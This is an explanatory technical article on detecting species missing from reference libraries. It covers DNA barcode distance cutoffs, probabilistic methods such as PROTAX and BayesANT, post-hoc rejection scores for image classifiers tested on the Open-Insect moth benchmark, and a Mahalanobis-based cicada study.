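Limiting the data to one region can also create a gap. Meyer and Paulay found that one appears when only cowries from the island of Moorea are included, because a cowrie's closest relatives usually live elsewhere. A regional library can therefore seem easy to use until someone brings in a specimen from outside the region, which is the case that matters to a border inspector checking for invasive species.

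### Cutoffs for one group or one library

The best cutoff differs between groups, which is a reason to fit it to the animals being identified. *DNA barcoding and molecular identification of field-collected Culicoides larvae*, on biting midges in Senegal, found that a cutoff of 4.3% to 4.4% gave the lowest combined error. *Barcoding and Border Biosecurity*, on aquarium fishes, found that the best cutoff by the same measure was 1.4% with the study's own barcodes and 0.8% after adding public ones.

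| Group | Best cutoff | Differences allowed in 658 bases | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| North American birds | 0.7% | 4 | Ratnasingham and Hebert |
| Aquarium fishes, with public barcodes | 0.8% | 5 | *Barcoding and Border Biosecurity* |
| Aquarium fishes, study's own barcodes | 1.4% | 9 | *Barcoding and Border Biosecurity* |
| Bavarian moths | 1.8% | 11 | Ratnasingham and Hebert |
| Cowries | 2.6% | 17 | Meyer and Paulay |
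| Biting midges | 4.3–4.4% | 28 | *Culicoides* study |

Using the midge cutoff for birds would merge many species, and using the bird cutoff for midges would reject many specimens that belong to listed species. The two fish rows show that the cutoff depends on the library as well as the group. Adding public barcodes also lowered the rate of correct identification by 4% to 15%, depending on the method. Mislabelled public sequences or additional close relatives could explain both changes. *Adhoc* describes software that calculates a cutoff for the user's library.

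A fitted cutoff still depends on the species already in the library. If the missing species include closer relatives than any pair in it, the cutoff will be too loose. The ant study, which tried four cutoffs on 253 barcodes, shows how easily a test can miss this problem. At 1%, 243 got the right name and 10 got none. At 5.75%, 246 got the right name, 6 got none and 1 got a wrong name. With no cutoff, still only one got a wrong name, so nearly every ant's species must have been in the library. The test measured how often a strict cutoff left ants of listed species unnamed, about 4% of the time, but it could not measure how well a cutoff prevents unlisted species from getting wrong names.

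### Holding out one species at a time

*Efficient alignment-free DNA barcode analytics* (Kuksa and Pavlovic, 2009) measured that protection by removing each species in each dataset from the library, one at a time, and testing whether a program would recognise its barcodes as new.

The program compared barcodes by how often each ten-base fragment occurred in them, without aligning them. It found the nearest barcode in the library and flagged the query as new if the distance to it was greater than the average distance between barcodes of that species. The cutoff therefore varied from species to species. Suppose the nearest species has three barcodes, with distances of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6 between them. The average is 0.4, so a query at 0.5 is new and a query at 0.3 gets the species' name. If the species has only one barcode, there are no distances to average, so the rule gives no cutoff.

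In a second experiment, Kuksa and Pavlovic also held out some barcodes of species that stayed in the library. The error rate then included both new species accepted as known and known species flagged as new.

| Dataset | Species | Held-out species accepted as known | Both errors combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bats of Guyana | 96 | 5.8% | 10.0% |
| *Astraptes* butterflies | 12 | 7.8% | 8.5% |
| ACG | 573 | 14.1% | 10.3% |
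| Fish of Australia | 211 | 16.2% | 14.9% |
| Birds of North America | 656 | 16.4% | 15.5% |
| Hesperiidae (skipper butterflies) | 364 | 17.5% | 10.9% |

The true positive rate, averaged over species, was thus between 82% and 94%. Kuksa and Pavlovic do not report the false positive rate separately. For bats, the combined error is well above the error on held-out species, which suggests that the rule flagged listed bats more often than it missed new ones.

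The averages combine most species, which the rule detected every time, with a minority that it missed almost every time. In the ACG dataset, the program made no errors on 474 of the 573 held-out species. For the average error rate over all species to be 14.1%, it must have accepted about 82% of the barcodes of the other 99. The figure for the North American birds is almost the same.

Kuksa and Pavlovic traced many of the misses to identical or nearly identical barcodes. In *Astraptes*, barcodes from one provisional species, SENNOV, exactly matched a barcode in another, YESENN. No cutoff can separate two species when their barcodes are identical, so telling them apart requires other evidence, such as another gene or the animal's anatomy.

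### Giving missing species a probability

A cutoff treats a distance just below it the same as a distance of zero. Somervuo, Koskela and colleagues (2015) proposed PROTAX, a method that returns probabilities instead, in *Unbiased probabilistic taxonomic classification for DNA barcoding*. It covers species with sequences in the library, species that have a name but no sequence, and species missing from the taxonomy.

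PROTAX starts at the highest rank and works down. At each group it divides the probability among the known branches and one extra branch for whatever is missing. A barcode might get 90% for a known genus, and PROTAX would then divide that 90% among the genus's known species and a missing one. The other 10% would stay with other genera, including genera missing from the taxonomy. The formula is

P(branch i) = wᵢ exp(sᵢ) / (w₀ exp(s₀) + w₁ exp(s₁) + … + wₙ exp(sₙ))

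where branch 0 is the missing one. Each s is a score based on how similar the barcode is to the sequences in that branch. Each known branch has a weight w of 1, and the missing branch has a weight u, the number of branches the user expects to be missing. This is the softmax formula of an image classifier with weights and an added term for "none of these".

Somervuo, Koskela and colleagues illustrate the formula with a genus of three known species, of which A and B have sequences and C does not. The score is −2 + 8 × similarity for A and B, 0.1 for C and 0 for a missing species. In practice, PROTAX fits the numbers in these scores to data. If a barcode has a similarity of 0.6 to A and 0.3 to B (real barcodes within a genus are much more alike), the exponentials of the scores are 16.4 for A, 1.5 for B, 1.1 for C and 1 for a missing species. The last value is then multiplied by u.

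The answer can depend on the value of u. Li and colleagues note that about 75% of Madagascar's ant species are undocumented. At that rate, a genus with three known species would have nine undocumented ones.

| Expected missing species (u) | A | B | C | Missing species |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 82.1% | 7.4% | 5.5% | 5.0% |
| 9 | 58.6% | 5.3% | 3.9% | 32.1% |
| 20 | 42.1% | 3.8% | 2.8% | 51.2% |

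The barcode and the library are the same in every row. Once u passes 16.4, a missing species becomes more likely than A.

Researchers have rarely used this option. Somervuo, Koskela and colleagues set u to 1 throughout, which one can do when nothing better is known, and Li and colleagues did the same when they adapted PROTAX to run about a thousand times faster on libraries the size of BOLD. If u is 1 and the scores are equal, the missing branch gets a quarter of the probability in a genus with three known species but only a hundredth in a genus with 99. Large tropical genera may well have more missing species than small ones, so the default could be least suitable where the most species are missing.

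### Are the probabilities right?

If PROTAX gives 100 identifications a probability of 80% each, about 80 should be correct. Somervuo, Yu and colleagues tested this on fungi, bacteria, mammals and insects in *Quantifying uncertainty of taxonomic placement in DNA barcoding and metabarcoding* and found close agreement. To imitate missing groups, they removed branches from the taxonomy and library and classified sequences from those branches. Such cases made up 100 of the 1,000 examples used to fit each model. The agreement may not hold at a site where most of the species are missing from the reference data.

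In the PROTAX tests, an identification counted as reliable if its probability was at least 90%. By that standard, PROTAX identified 74% of the test sequences to species for Greenland insects, 46% for mammals and 15% for fungi. The insect taxonomy covered only Greenland, while the mammal and fungal taxonomies were worldwide. Among DNA fragments from the blood meals of leeches in Vietnam and Laos, one possible match was the giant muntjac, an endangered deer, with a probability of 43%. Under a best-match rule, the deer could have been reported without any indication of that uncertainty.

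A second kind of prior concerns which species occur at a site. To identify fungi from logs in Finland, Somervuo, Yu and colleagues first treated all 130,795 species in the taxonomy as equally likely, and 3% of the identifications counted as reliable. They then gave 90% of the prior probability to the 4,718 species known from Finland, and the share rose to 14%. Nobody knew the true species in the sawdust samples, so the rise shows greater confidence but doesn't establish greater accuracy.

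Zito, Rigon and Dunson (2022), in *Inferring taxonomic placement from DNA barcoding allowing discovery of new taxa*, point out that PROTAX can detect too many or too few new species if its training data are unrepresentative. Their alternative, BayesANT, uses "species sampling" priors at every rank. These priors treat the library as a series of draws and include some chance that the next draw belongs to a new taxon. In the simplest version, that chance is a/(a + n), where n is the number of sequences so far and a is a constant. If a is 5, the chance is 5% after 95 sequences and 0.5% after 995. BayesANT did well on real data in which many test sequences belonged to taxa absent from the training data. But collectors do not draw specimens at random, so a prior based on a library of common, well-studied species could still make new species seem too rare.

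Recent work uses neural networks trained on millions of barcodes, most of them without species names. *Enhancing DNA Foundation Models to Address Masking Inefficiencies* (2025) uses 2.4 million distinct insect barcodes, with a test set of about 3,400 from species absent from the named training data. *BarcodeMAE+* (2026) also uses this test and adds two for fungi, one with 526 yeast sequences and one with 3,136 sequences from filamentous fungi, after removing every species that also occurs in the training set. The tests measure whether a model can place an unlisted species in the right genus. Because every query belongs to an unlisted species, they don't measure how often a model would mistake a listed species for a new one.

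## Scores that try to detect an unlisted species

A DNA laboratory can reject a specimen whose barcode is too far from everything in the reference library. An ordinary image classifier has no such check, so developers add one by calculating a rejection score for each photograph and withholding the species name when the score is above a threshold. Many of these scores, called post-hoc scores, need no further training because they use logits or features the network already produces.

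### Scores from the logits

Four common scores use only the logits z₁ to zₙ of the n listed species:

| Rejection score | Formula |
|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 1 − max pᵢ |
| Temperature scaling | 1 − max pᵢ(T), where pᵢ(T) = exp(zᵢ/T) / (exp(z₁/T) + … + exp(zₙ/T)) |
| Maximum logit | −max zᵢ |
| Energy | −log(exp(z₁) + … + exp(zₙ)) |

The first score, "softmax" for short, is high when even the most probable species has a low probability. Dan Hendrycks and Kevin Gimpel proposed it in 2016 as a baseline for other methods. Temperature scaling divides every logit by the same positive number T before the softmax step. Developers choose T to make the probabilities fit the correct labels as well as possible on held-out photographs of listed species. AUROC depends only on how a score ranks photographs, so temperature scaling can change it only by changing that ranking. The maximum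 logit and energy scores skip the division that turns logits into probabilities, so they keep information about the overall size of the logits.

Three sets of logits show the differences. The first belongs to the Jersey tiger that the three-species classifier named as a scarlet tiger.

| Logits | Softmax score | Softmax score with T = 2 | Maximum logit score | Energy score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
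| 6, 2, 1 | 0.024 | 0.179 | −6 | −6.02 |
| 1, −3, −4 | 0.024 | 0.179 | −1 | −1.02 |
| 6, 6, 1 | 0.502 | 0.520 | −6 | −6.70 |

Each logit in the second row is 5 lower than in the first, so the two photographs have the same softmax probabilities at any temperature. But their energies differ by 5, and a threshold of −3 on the energy score would reject only the second photograph.

In the third row, two species tie for first place. Softmax ranks this photograph as the most suspicious of the three, while energy ranks it as the least suspicious because both large exponentials go into the sum. Energy should therefore help when an unlisted moth produces low logits for every species, but it can make detection worse when the moth resembles several listed species.

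Energy and the maximum logit usually rank photographs in a similar order. The energy score is never higher than the maximum logit score, and it is lower by at most log n, where n is the number of listed species. For a list of 2,497 species, log n is 7.8. The gap is normally much smaller, since only species with logits near the highest add much to the sum in the energy score.

### Scores from the features

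Other scores go back a step, to the features from which the network calculates the logits. The Mahalanobis distance measures how far a photograph's features f are from the average features μ of a listed species:

d² = (f − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f − μ)

Here Σ is the covariance matrix, which describes how much the features vary within species and how they vary together. The rejection score is the smallest d² over all listed species. Suppose two uncorrelated features have standard deviations of 2 and 0.5 within a species. A moth that differs from the species average only on the first feature, by 2 units, has a d² of (2/2)² = 1. If it differs by 2 units only on the second feature, its d² is (2/0.5)² = 16, because members of the species rarely vary that much on the second feature. A variant, the relative Mahalanobis distance, subtracts the d² to the average of all training photographs, which gives less weight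 to features that do little to separate the species.

The nearest-neighbour score is the distance from a photograph's features to those of its k-th closest training photograph, where the developer chooses k. Unlike the Mahalanobis distance, it doesn't assume that each species' features form a single cloud around their average, but the developer has to store the features of the training photographs.

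OpenMax, which Abhijit Bendale and Terrance Boult published in 2016, was the first deep-learning method for open-set recognition. It works as follows:

1. For each listed species, average the logits of the training photographs that the network names correctly.
2. Measure how far those photographs are from the average, and fit a Weibull distribution, a curve used for extreme values, to the largest distances.
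3. For a new photograph, use the curves to give each of the top few species a share r between 0 and 1. The share is near 1 if the photograph is further from the species' average than almost any genuine member.
4. Reduce each logit to zᵢ(1 − rᵢ), and add up the removed amounts, rᵢzᵢ, to make a logit for an extra "unknown" class.
5. Apply softmax to all n + 1 logits.

If the logits are 6, 2 and 1 and OpenMax moves a 0.7 share of only the first species' logit to the unknown class, the new logits are 1.8, 2 and 1. The unknown class gets a logit of 4.2 and a probability of 80.5%. OpenMax adds the "none of these" option that softmax lacks, much as PROTAX does for DNA.

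### Thirty-eight methods tested on moths

Chen and colleagues used their Open-Insect collection to compare 36 existing methods and two of their own. They trained a ResNet-50 for each of three regions on photographs reduced to 126 by 126 pixels.

| Region | Listed species | Training photographs | Local unlisted species | Photographs of local unlisted species |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Northeastern North America | 2,497 | 870,336 | 617 | 113,634 |
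| Western Europe | 2,603 | 1,177,125 | 458 | 78,648 |
| Central America | 636 | 72,188 | 1,724 | 111,879 |

The local test set represents moths that nobody has documented in the region yet. Chen and colleagues built it by extending each region by 1 degree of latitude and 3 degrees of longitude, then taking the species recorded in the larger area that were not on the region's list. The non-local set simulates the arrival of foreign moths, using 95,597 photographs of 4,662 Australian species. The non-moth set has 35,000 photographs, mostly of other insects, with some arachnids. In northeastern North America, 75% of the local unlisted species share a genus with a listed species, compared with 12% of the Australian ones.

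The table gives the AUROC of the main post-hoc scores in percent, averaged over three training runs. "North America" means the northeastern region.

| Score | Local moths, North America | Local moths, Western Europe | Local moths, Central America | Non-moths, North America | Non-moths, Western Europe | Non-moths, Central America |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 86.7 | 86.0 | 86.7 | 94.3 | 94.5 | 89.0 |
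| Temperature scaling | 86.8 | 86.0 | 85.0 | 94.1 | 94.5 | 89.3 |
| Maximum logit | 73.8 | 70.7 | 86.5 | 91.4 | 89.3 | 91.6 |
| Energy | 72.8 | 69.7 | 85.3 | 91.0 | 88.8 | 91.8 |
| Mahalanobis | 73.6 | 71.7 | 82.1 | 94.4 | 94.1 | 92.1 |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 79.9 | 79.2 | 85.0 | 90.4 | 90.5 | 91.9 |
| Nearest neighbour | 64.3 | 67.3 | 80.9 | 70.3 | 74.8 | 88.3 |
| OpenMax | 70.0 | 68.9 | 81.9 | 63.8 | 60.0 | 86.6 |

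Softmax reached about 86% to 87% on local moths in every region, and only its close variants did as well or slightly better. On Australian moths it scored 93.6%, 93.2% and 88.0%. The local moths were the hardest set for most scores, probably because more of them are close relatives of listed species.

Energy scored 85.3% on local moths in Central America but about 70% to 73% in the two northern regions. Ties between similar species could explain part of this drop, since the northern lists are about four times as long, but the maximum logit score doesn't add up the logits of tied species and it dropped slightly further. Both scores keep the overall size of the logits, so this size was apparently a poor guide to unlisted moths in the north. The northern models were also trained on 12 to 16 times as many photographs, so the comparison does not separate the effect of the longer list from that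 of the extra data.

Softmax is also fast and needs no setup. It took about 8 seconds to process 4,000 photographs, while OpenMax took 34 seconds, the Mahalanobis distance 67 seconds, and a method called KL matching almost 20 minutes. Speed matters for a camera trap that takes photographs all season and may have little computing power.

### Rankings that change with the benchmark

Researchers often train a classifier on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs of objects and animals, and test whether a score can detect pictures from a very different collection, such as close-ups of textures. Several recent scores beat softmax by a wide margin on these earlier benchmarks, but the gains did not carry over consistently to Open-Insect.

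An earlier version of the paper, *Open-Set Recognition of Novel Species in Biodiversity Monitoring* (Chen, Lang and colleagues, 2025), suggested that the newer methods may be better at detecting coarse differences, or changes in how images look, than new moth species. The Central American results fit this, since energy beat softmax there on non-moths but not on local moths. But in the two northern regions, softmax beat energy on non-moths as well, so the coarseness of the difference can't fully explain the results.

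Retraining a network can change how the scores rank, even when the test photographs stay the same. In the earlier version, which used a single training run, the nearest-neighbour score had the highest AUROC of any post-hoc method on non-moths in northeastern North America, at 95.8%. When Chen and colleagues trained the same network twice more, the score's AUROC was 20.4% in one run and 94.8% in the other. An AUROC of 20% means that listed moths usually got higher rejection scores than the non-moths. A developer could not predict from the formula that one of the three runs would behave this way.

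The weights from which training starts also affect how well these scores work. When Chen and colleagues started the Central American model from ImageNet weights instead of random ones, the relative Mahalanobis distance improved from 85.0% to 89.0% on local moths and overtook softmax, which fell from 86.7% to 86.0%. ODIN, which combines temperature scaling with small changes to the image, fell from 83.5% to 69.8%.

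Studies of larger animals have found similar reversals. In *Nearest-Class Mean and Logits Agreement for Wildlife Open-Set Recognition*, Huo, Muthivhi and colleagues (2025) trained one classifier on ten groups of African animals and another on 18 groups from Sweden. They tested nine methods on unlisted animals, mostly African ones such as zebras and giraffes. PostMax, which adjusts the logits for the overall size of the features, ranked first for the African classifier (94.2%) but seventh for the Swedish one (80.6%). NNGuide, which adjusts the classifier's confidence by the distance to nearby training photographs, ranked first for the Swedish classifier (97.8%) and seventh for the African one (92.9%). Softmax scored 93.1% and 91.2%.

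For the African classifier, eight of the nine methods were within 2 points of one another, so their ranking means less than it seems to. For the Swedish classifier, the gap between PostMax and NNGuide was 17 points. Huo and colleagues propose a method that compares the softmax probabilities with a second set based on distances to the average features of each group. It gives a photograph a high rejection score when the two sets disagree or don't clearly favour one group. This method came third for the African classifier and second for the Swedish one. Both classifiers used features from BioCLIP 2, a network trained on a very wide range of organisms, probably including many of the supposedly unlisted animals.

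Several of the same researchers had already tested a classifier for buffalo, elephant, lion, leopard and rhino on six other African mammals in *Improving Wildlife Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Muthivhi, Gustafsson and colleagues, 2025). With features from an ImageNet network, softmax (74.4%), the maximum logit (75.0%) and energy (75.1%) scored almost the same. GROOD, which also uses distances to class averages, did best with 82.4%. In the comparison by Huo and colleagues, GROOD came sixth for the African classifier and eighth for the Swedish one. The choice of network also had a large effect, as softmax dropped to 63.5% on the same six mammals with features from the original BioCLIP.

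Córdova, da Silva Torres and colleagues (2025), in *Novelty Recognition*, studied fish on a conveyor belt, as a camera on a North Sea trawler might see them. They listed four species, including plaice and sole, and used five others as unlisted species in five different combinations. Their simplest method compares a fish's distance to its nearest training photograph with its distance to the nearest photograph of any other species:

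R = distance to nearest / distance to nearest of another species

If the distances are 2 and 4, R is 0.5 and the fish gets the name of its nearest neighbour. If they are 9 and 10, R is 0.9 and the fish is rejected, because 0.9 is above 0.626, one of the thresholds used in the study. By the triangle inequality, this threshold also limits an accepted fish's distance from its nearest neighbour to 1.67 times the distance between the two neighbours.

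This method had an AUROC of 92%, against 89% for a support vector machine and 74% for a much more elaborate neural network that models each species as a set of bell-shaped clusters. The study didn't include softmax, the usual baseline, so it doesn't show whether the ratio would beat it. The result also depended on which fish were unlisted. The system gave a listed name to 6% of the unlisted fish in the easiest combination and 33% in the hardest. In the hardest combination, all 35 of the unlisted fish that it called grey gurnard were whiting, which look quite similar.

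A developer can't safely choose a score based on results for other animals. They need to compare scores, including softmax, using the intended network and species and several training runs.

### Training with auxiliary species

A post-hoc score can use only what a network has learned from the listed species. Another approach is to train the network to respond differently to photographs of auxiliary species, which are species outside the list.

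Outlier exposure does this with the softmax probabilities. For each auxiliary photograph it adds a penalty, −(log p₁ + … + log pₙ)/n, which is lowest when every listed species has the same probability. Energy training uses two cutoffs instead, a lower one, a, for listed species and a higher one, b, for auxiliary ones. With energy E, the penalties are:

- for a listed photograph, the square of E − a if E is above a, and otherwise zero
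- for an auxiliary photograph, the square of b − E if E is below b, and otherwise zero

If a is −6 and b is −2, a photograph with an energy of −4 gets a penalty of 4 whether it is listed or auxiliary. Training pushes its energy towards −6 if it is listed and towards −2 if it is auxiliary. A third method, MixOE, blends listed and auxiliary photographs and trains the network to be less certain as the auxiliary photograph's share of the blend grows.

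Chen and colleagues added two simple methods of their own, both of which give the network a second final layer during training. In NovelBranch, this layer has one extra class for all the auxiliary species, and in Extended it has one for each. The rejection score still comes from the original layer, so the auxiliary photographs help only by changing the features that both layers use.

They used 8,000 auxiliary moth species in each northern region and 4,000 in Central America, with 20 photographs of each species. None of these species were in the test sets. They also excluded any genus that had unlisted test species but no listed species, since a model might otherwise learn to reject the whole genus and score better than it would on unfamiliar moths.

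The table shows the AUROC, in percent, on local moths. For each method that uses auxiliary species, it gives the best result among four post-hoc scores.

| Training | North America | Western Europe | Central America |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listed species only, softmax score | 86.7 | 86.0 | 86.7 |
| Outlier exposure | 79.8 | 75.4 | 89.5 |
| Energy training | 87.4 | 84.6 | 90.0 |
| MixOE | 87.0 | 85.7 | 86.2 |
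| NovelBranch | 85.5 | 83.9 | 87.8 |
| Extended | 83.5 | 82.6 | 86.9 |

Auxiliary species clearly helped only in Central America, where listed species had the fewest training photographs. The 0.7-point gain in North America is too small to rely on, because Chen and colleagues ran each auxiliary method only once.

The score has to suit the way the classifier was trained. With outlier exposure in North America, the softmax score reached 79.8% on local moths, but the energy score reached only 55.8%, close to guessing. Outlier exposure makes the probabilities equal for auxiliary species, but it doesn't keep the logits low. If the logits are all equally high, the softmax score is high and the energy score is low.

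The choice of auxiliary photographs also matters. Chen and colleagues repeated energy training for Central America with TinyImageNet, a set of small pictures of everyday objects and animals. The AUROC on local moths was 85.3%, compared with 90.1% with auxiliary moths. The generic pictures were no better than softmax without auxiliary data. On non-moths, the generic pictures did better, with 93.9% compared with 91.3% for the moths. In another test, which kept the number of auxiliary photographs at 80,000, using more species with fewer photographs of each improved detection of local moths.

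Chen and colleagues also report a measure stricter than AUROC. This measure counts a listed moth as a success only if the system accepts it and names it correctly. In one run for Central America, the average AUROC over the three test sets was 91.7% for energy training and 87.6% for softmax. On the stricter measure, the figures were 80.4% and 79.5%, so energy training's lead shrank from 4.1 percentage points to 0.9.

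### Hiding the moth or the background

A rejection score could detect unlisted species by the background rather than the organism, if photographs of those species tended to show different leaves or walls. Chen and colleagues tested for this on 859 photographs of listed moths and 1,433 of local unlisted moths from Central America. They used software to outline each moth, then covered either the moth or the background with the average colour of the nearby pixels.

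| Photograph | AUROC, softmax | Listed moths named correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 80.0% | 71.0% |
| Moth covered | 46.6% | 1.6% |
| Background covered | 76.0% | 64.1% |

Given only the background and the moth's outline, the network did no better than guessing. Covering the background lowered AUROC by 4 points, and Chen and colleagues think this may be because the software often missed legs and antennae, which were then covered too. The test rules out the background as the main source of information in these photographs. It doesn't check for differences in sharpness or colour on the moth itself, which can arise when photographs come from different cameras.

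### The moths from Panama

The 197 photographs from Barro Colorado Island allow a more realistic test, because many of the species in them are probably undescribed. Chen and colleagues set each post-hoc method's threshold so that it mistakenly flagged at most 5% of listed moths, then measured the share of the Panama moths it flagged. They plotted the results but did not report the numbers. Methods with a higher AUROC on the Central American local moths also tended to flag more of the Panama moths, which suggests that the larger test set is a reasonable guide for choosing a method.

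A score with a good AUROC may still detect only a modest share of unlisted species at a 5% false positive rate. If the rejection scores of listed and unlisted moths followed two bell curves of equal width, a score with an AUROC of 86.7% would flag about 47% of the unlisted moths at that rate. This is a rough guide, because real scores may not follow such curves.

The earlier version of the paper used a looser threshold, chosen to catch 95% of the Central American local moths. At that threshold, a variant of softmax flagged 192 of the Panama photographs of unlisted species, or 97.5% of them. It also wrongly flagged 37 photographs of listed species, so 83.8% of its flags were correct. The 37 false alarms came from only 27 listed species, an average of more than one per species. The six methods that Chen and colleagues tested this way caught between 94% and 99% of the probably undescribed moths,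 and each raised 26 to 37 false alarms.

### CUBE

The highest published figures for Open-Insect come from *CUBE* (Tan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which uses auxiliary species to draw a separate boundary around each listed species. An unlisted moth may look unlike most listed species but very similar to one or two of them. *CUBE* therefore finds the few listed species that each auxiliary photograph most resembles, and trains the network to lower the probabilities of those species in particular.

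Each listed species also gets an "exit" logit e alongside its ordinary logit z. The probability that a photograph lies outside that species is

π = exp(e) / (exp(z) + exp(e))

so a photograph with a z of 6 and an e of 7 has a 73% probability of being outside. During training, photographs of a listed species push its exit probability towards 0, and similar-looking auxiliary photographs push it towards 1.

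CUBE also stores the average features of every auxiliary species. A new photograph gets a higher rejection score if it is closer to one of these averages than to the average of the species the classifier has chosen. Another part of the score comes from BioCLIP, which checks how well the photograph fits the names of the chosen species, genus and family. A version called CUBE-E adds the distance between where the photograph was taken and the usual range of the species.

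CUBE-E's mean AUROC on the Central American data is 98.4%, and it names 95.2% of listed moths correctly. Without location, CUBE averages 97.9%. Neither figure is comparable with the 87.9% that softmax averages in the original benchmark. Tan and colleagues used a newer network, ConvNeXt-T, and larger photographs of 224 by 224 pixels. Their step-by-step results show how much of the gain on local moths came from these changes:

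| System, Central America | AUROC on local moths | Listed moths named correctly |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 with softmax, original benchmark | 86.7% | 85.4% |
| ConvNeXt-T, listed species only | 92.9% | 93.7% |
| With basic auxiliary training | 94.9% | 93.5% |
| CUBE | 95.8% | 94.9% |
| CUBE-E | 96.0% | 95.2% |

About two-thirds of the 9.1-point difference between the original softmax result and CUBE was present before the network was trained on any auxiliary photographs. Most of the rest came from basic auxiliary training. Tan and colleagues also retrained Extended with the new network and the larger photographs, which raised its result on local moths from 86.9% in the original benchmark to 95.0%. The fair estimate of CUBE's own contribution is therefore its 0.8-point gain over the retrained Extended, which is small but statistically significant over five training runs.

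Location helped most on the non-local moths, where CUBE-E raised the AUROC from 98.7% to 99.7%. This was the easiest test for location because those moths are all Australian species, so their coordinates can show that they are unlisted. CUBE-E added 0.2 points on local moths and lowered the AUROC on the Panama photographs from 96.1% to 95.7%.

At a threshold that flagged 95% of the Panama moths, CUBE also flagged 16.1% of the listed moths. If the listed photographs were the 18,163 in the standard Central American test set, CUBE would flag about 2,900 of them along with 187 Panama moths, so only 6% of the flagged photographs would show an unlisted species. The percentage would be much higher in a real Panamanian trap, where unlisted moths are far more common than they are here. The listed and unlisted photographs also came from different sources, so part of the 96.1% may reflect differences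 between the photographs rather than between the species.

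## Why close relatives of listed species are accepted

Most rejection scores were less accurate on Open-Insect's local moths, many of them close relatives of listed species, than on its Australian moths. The reasons are easier to see in a study of cicadas, because its classifier uses 20 body measurements instead of thousands of learned features.

### Five cicadas, omitted one at a time

*From Numerical Taxonomy to Classifier Modeling* (Hsieh and Li, 2026) uses 70 adult cicadas from five Taiwanese species of the genus *Euterpnosia*. Species in this genus can have different songs but look much alike as museum specimens. The study uses 20 measurements that do not require spreading the wings. Seventeen are ratios between distances on the body, and three are distances in millimetres.

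The classifier was a multinomial regression, which calculates a logit for each species from the measurements and then applies softmax. Hsieh and Li divided the specimens into five parts, trained on four and tested on the fifth, and repeated this with 20 different divisions. The classifier named 96.57% of the held-out specimens correctly.

They added a distance check to reject unlisted species:

1. Average the measurements of each listed species to find its centre.
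2. Calculate one covariance matrix from the variation within all the listed species, and halve the entries that describe how two measurements vary together. This makes the matrix more stable when there are few specimens.
3. Calculate the squared Mahalanobis distance of each training specimen from the centre of its own species, leaving that specimen out of the average.
4. Pool these distances across species and use their 95th percentile as the cutoff.
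5. Reject a new specimen if its squared distance from the centre of the species that the classifier chose is above the cutoff.

Hsieh and Li tested the check by omitting each species in turn and recalculating the regression, centres, covariance and cutoff from the other four. The last column of the table is calculated from the balanced accuracies they report.

| Species | Specimens | Named correctly when listed | Rejected when omitted | 95% interval for rejection | Specimens of the other four species accepted and named correctly |
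|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *E. chilanensis* | 11 | 99.5% | 100% | 100–100% | 87% |
| *E. olivacea* | 25 | 98.0% | 100% | 100–100% | 88% |
| *E. hoppo* | 10 | 90.0% | 92.0% | 76.0–100% | 86% |
| *E. varicolor* | 15 | 99.3% | 35.0% | 13.2–58.7% | 89% |
| *E. alpina* | 9 | 86.7% | 21.1% | 0–45.5% | 90% |

The third column comes from a version of the classifier that could drop some of the measurements and was 95.93% accurate overall. It recognised *E. chilanensis* and *E. varicolor* equally well when they were listed. When they were omitted, the distance check rejected every *E. chilanensis* specimen but accepted 65% of the *E. varicolor* specimens as another species.

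The samples are small. Hsieh and Li calculated the intervals by resampling the specimens, so a species with no misses gets an interval of 100–100% however few specimens it has. If the true rejection rate for *E. chilanensis* were 76%, the check would still reject all 11 specimens about 5% of the time. We can't tell from these data whether *E. alpina* or *E. varicolor* is harder to detect, but the gap between these two and the other three is too wide to attribute to chance.

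Hsieh and Li also tried an agreement rule on specimens of listed species. Five further models each compare one species with the other four. The system gives a name only if the model for the chosen species scores at least 0.60 and the other four models all score below 0.40. It gave a name in 82.00% of 1,400 test identifications, and 98.61% of those names were correct. Of the roughly 250 names it withheld, about 40 would have been wrong. Requiring a minimum probability from the 20-measurement classifier did slightly better, with 99.83% correct at the same coverage. Hsieh and Li chose these cutoffs after seeing the results, so the percentages may be a little high. The omission test used only the distance check, so it doesn't show whether the agreement rule would withhold names from *E. alpina* specimens when that species is omitted.

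Hsieh and Li conclude that a specimen is "unknown" only relative to a reference library. The same *E. alpina* specimen is listed in one test and unlisted in the next, although its measurements have not changed. A system can detect an unknown specimen only if its measurements are far enough from those of the species in the library. Hsieh and Li therefore recommend testing with "challenge taxa", species chosen because they resemble the listed ones. Omitting species at random may mostly remove distinctive ones and make the check look safer than it is.

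### The overlap limit

A classifier may accept a close relative because the relative's features overlap with those of a listed species. The amount of overlap limits how well any rejection score calculated from those features can separate the two.

A threshold on a score divides all possible feature values x into a flagged region and an accepted one. Let p(x) be the density of listed inputs and q(x) the density of unlisted ones. The true positive rate is the share of q in the flagged region, and the false positive rate is the share of p there. Therefore

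true positive rate − false positive rate = ∫ (q(x) − p(x)) dx over the flagged region ≤ ½ ∫ |q(x) − p(x)| dx over all x

The right-hand side is the total variation distance between listed and unlisted inputs. It is 0 if the two distributions are identical and 1 if they never overlap. The difference between the rates is largest when the system flags exactly the values where unlisted inputs are denser than listed ones. Flagging any other value adds more to the false positive rate than to the true positive rate.

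Suppose a single measurement is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 for both listed and unlisted inputs. The best rule flags everything on the unlisted side of the midpoint between the two means. If the means are 0.5 apart, this rule flags 59.9% of unlisted inputs and 40.1% of listed ones, a difference of 0.20. If they are 3 apart, it flags 93.3% and 6.7%, a difference of 0.87.

| Distance between means | Largest possible difference between the rates | Highest true positive rate at a 5% false positive rate | Highest AUROC |
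|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.20 | 13% | 64% |
| 1 | 0.38 | 26% | 76% |
| 3 | 0.87 | 91% | 98% |

A more elaborate score cannot exceed these values without new evidence. Two cicadas with overlapping body measurements may have quite different songs, in which case adding song to the features would increase the total variation distance.

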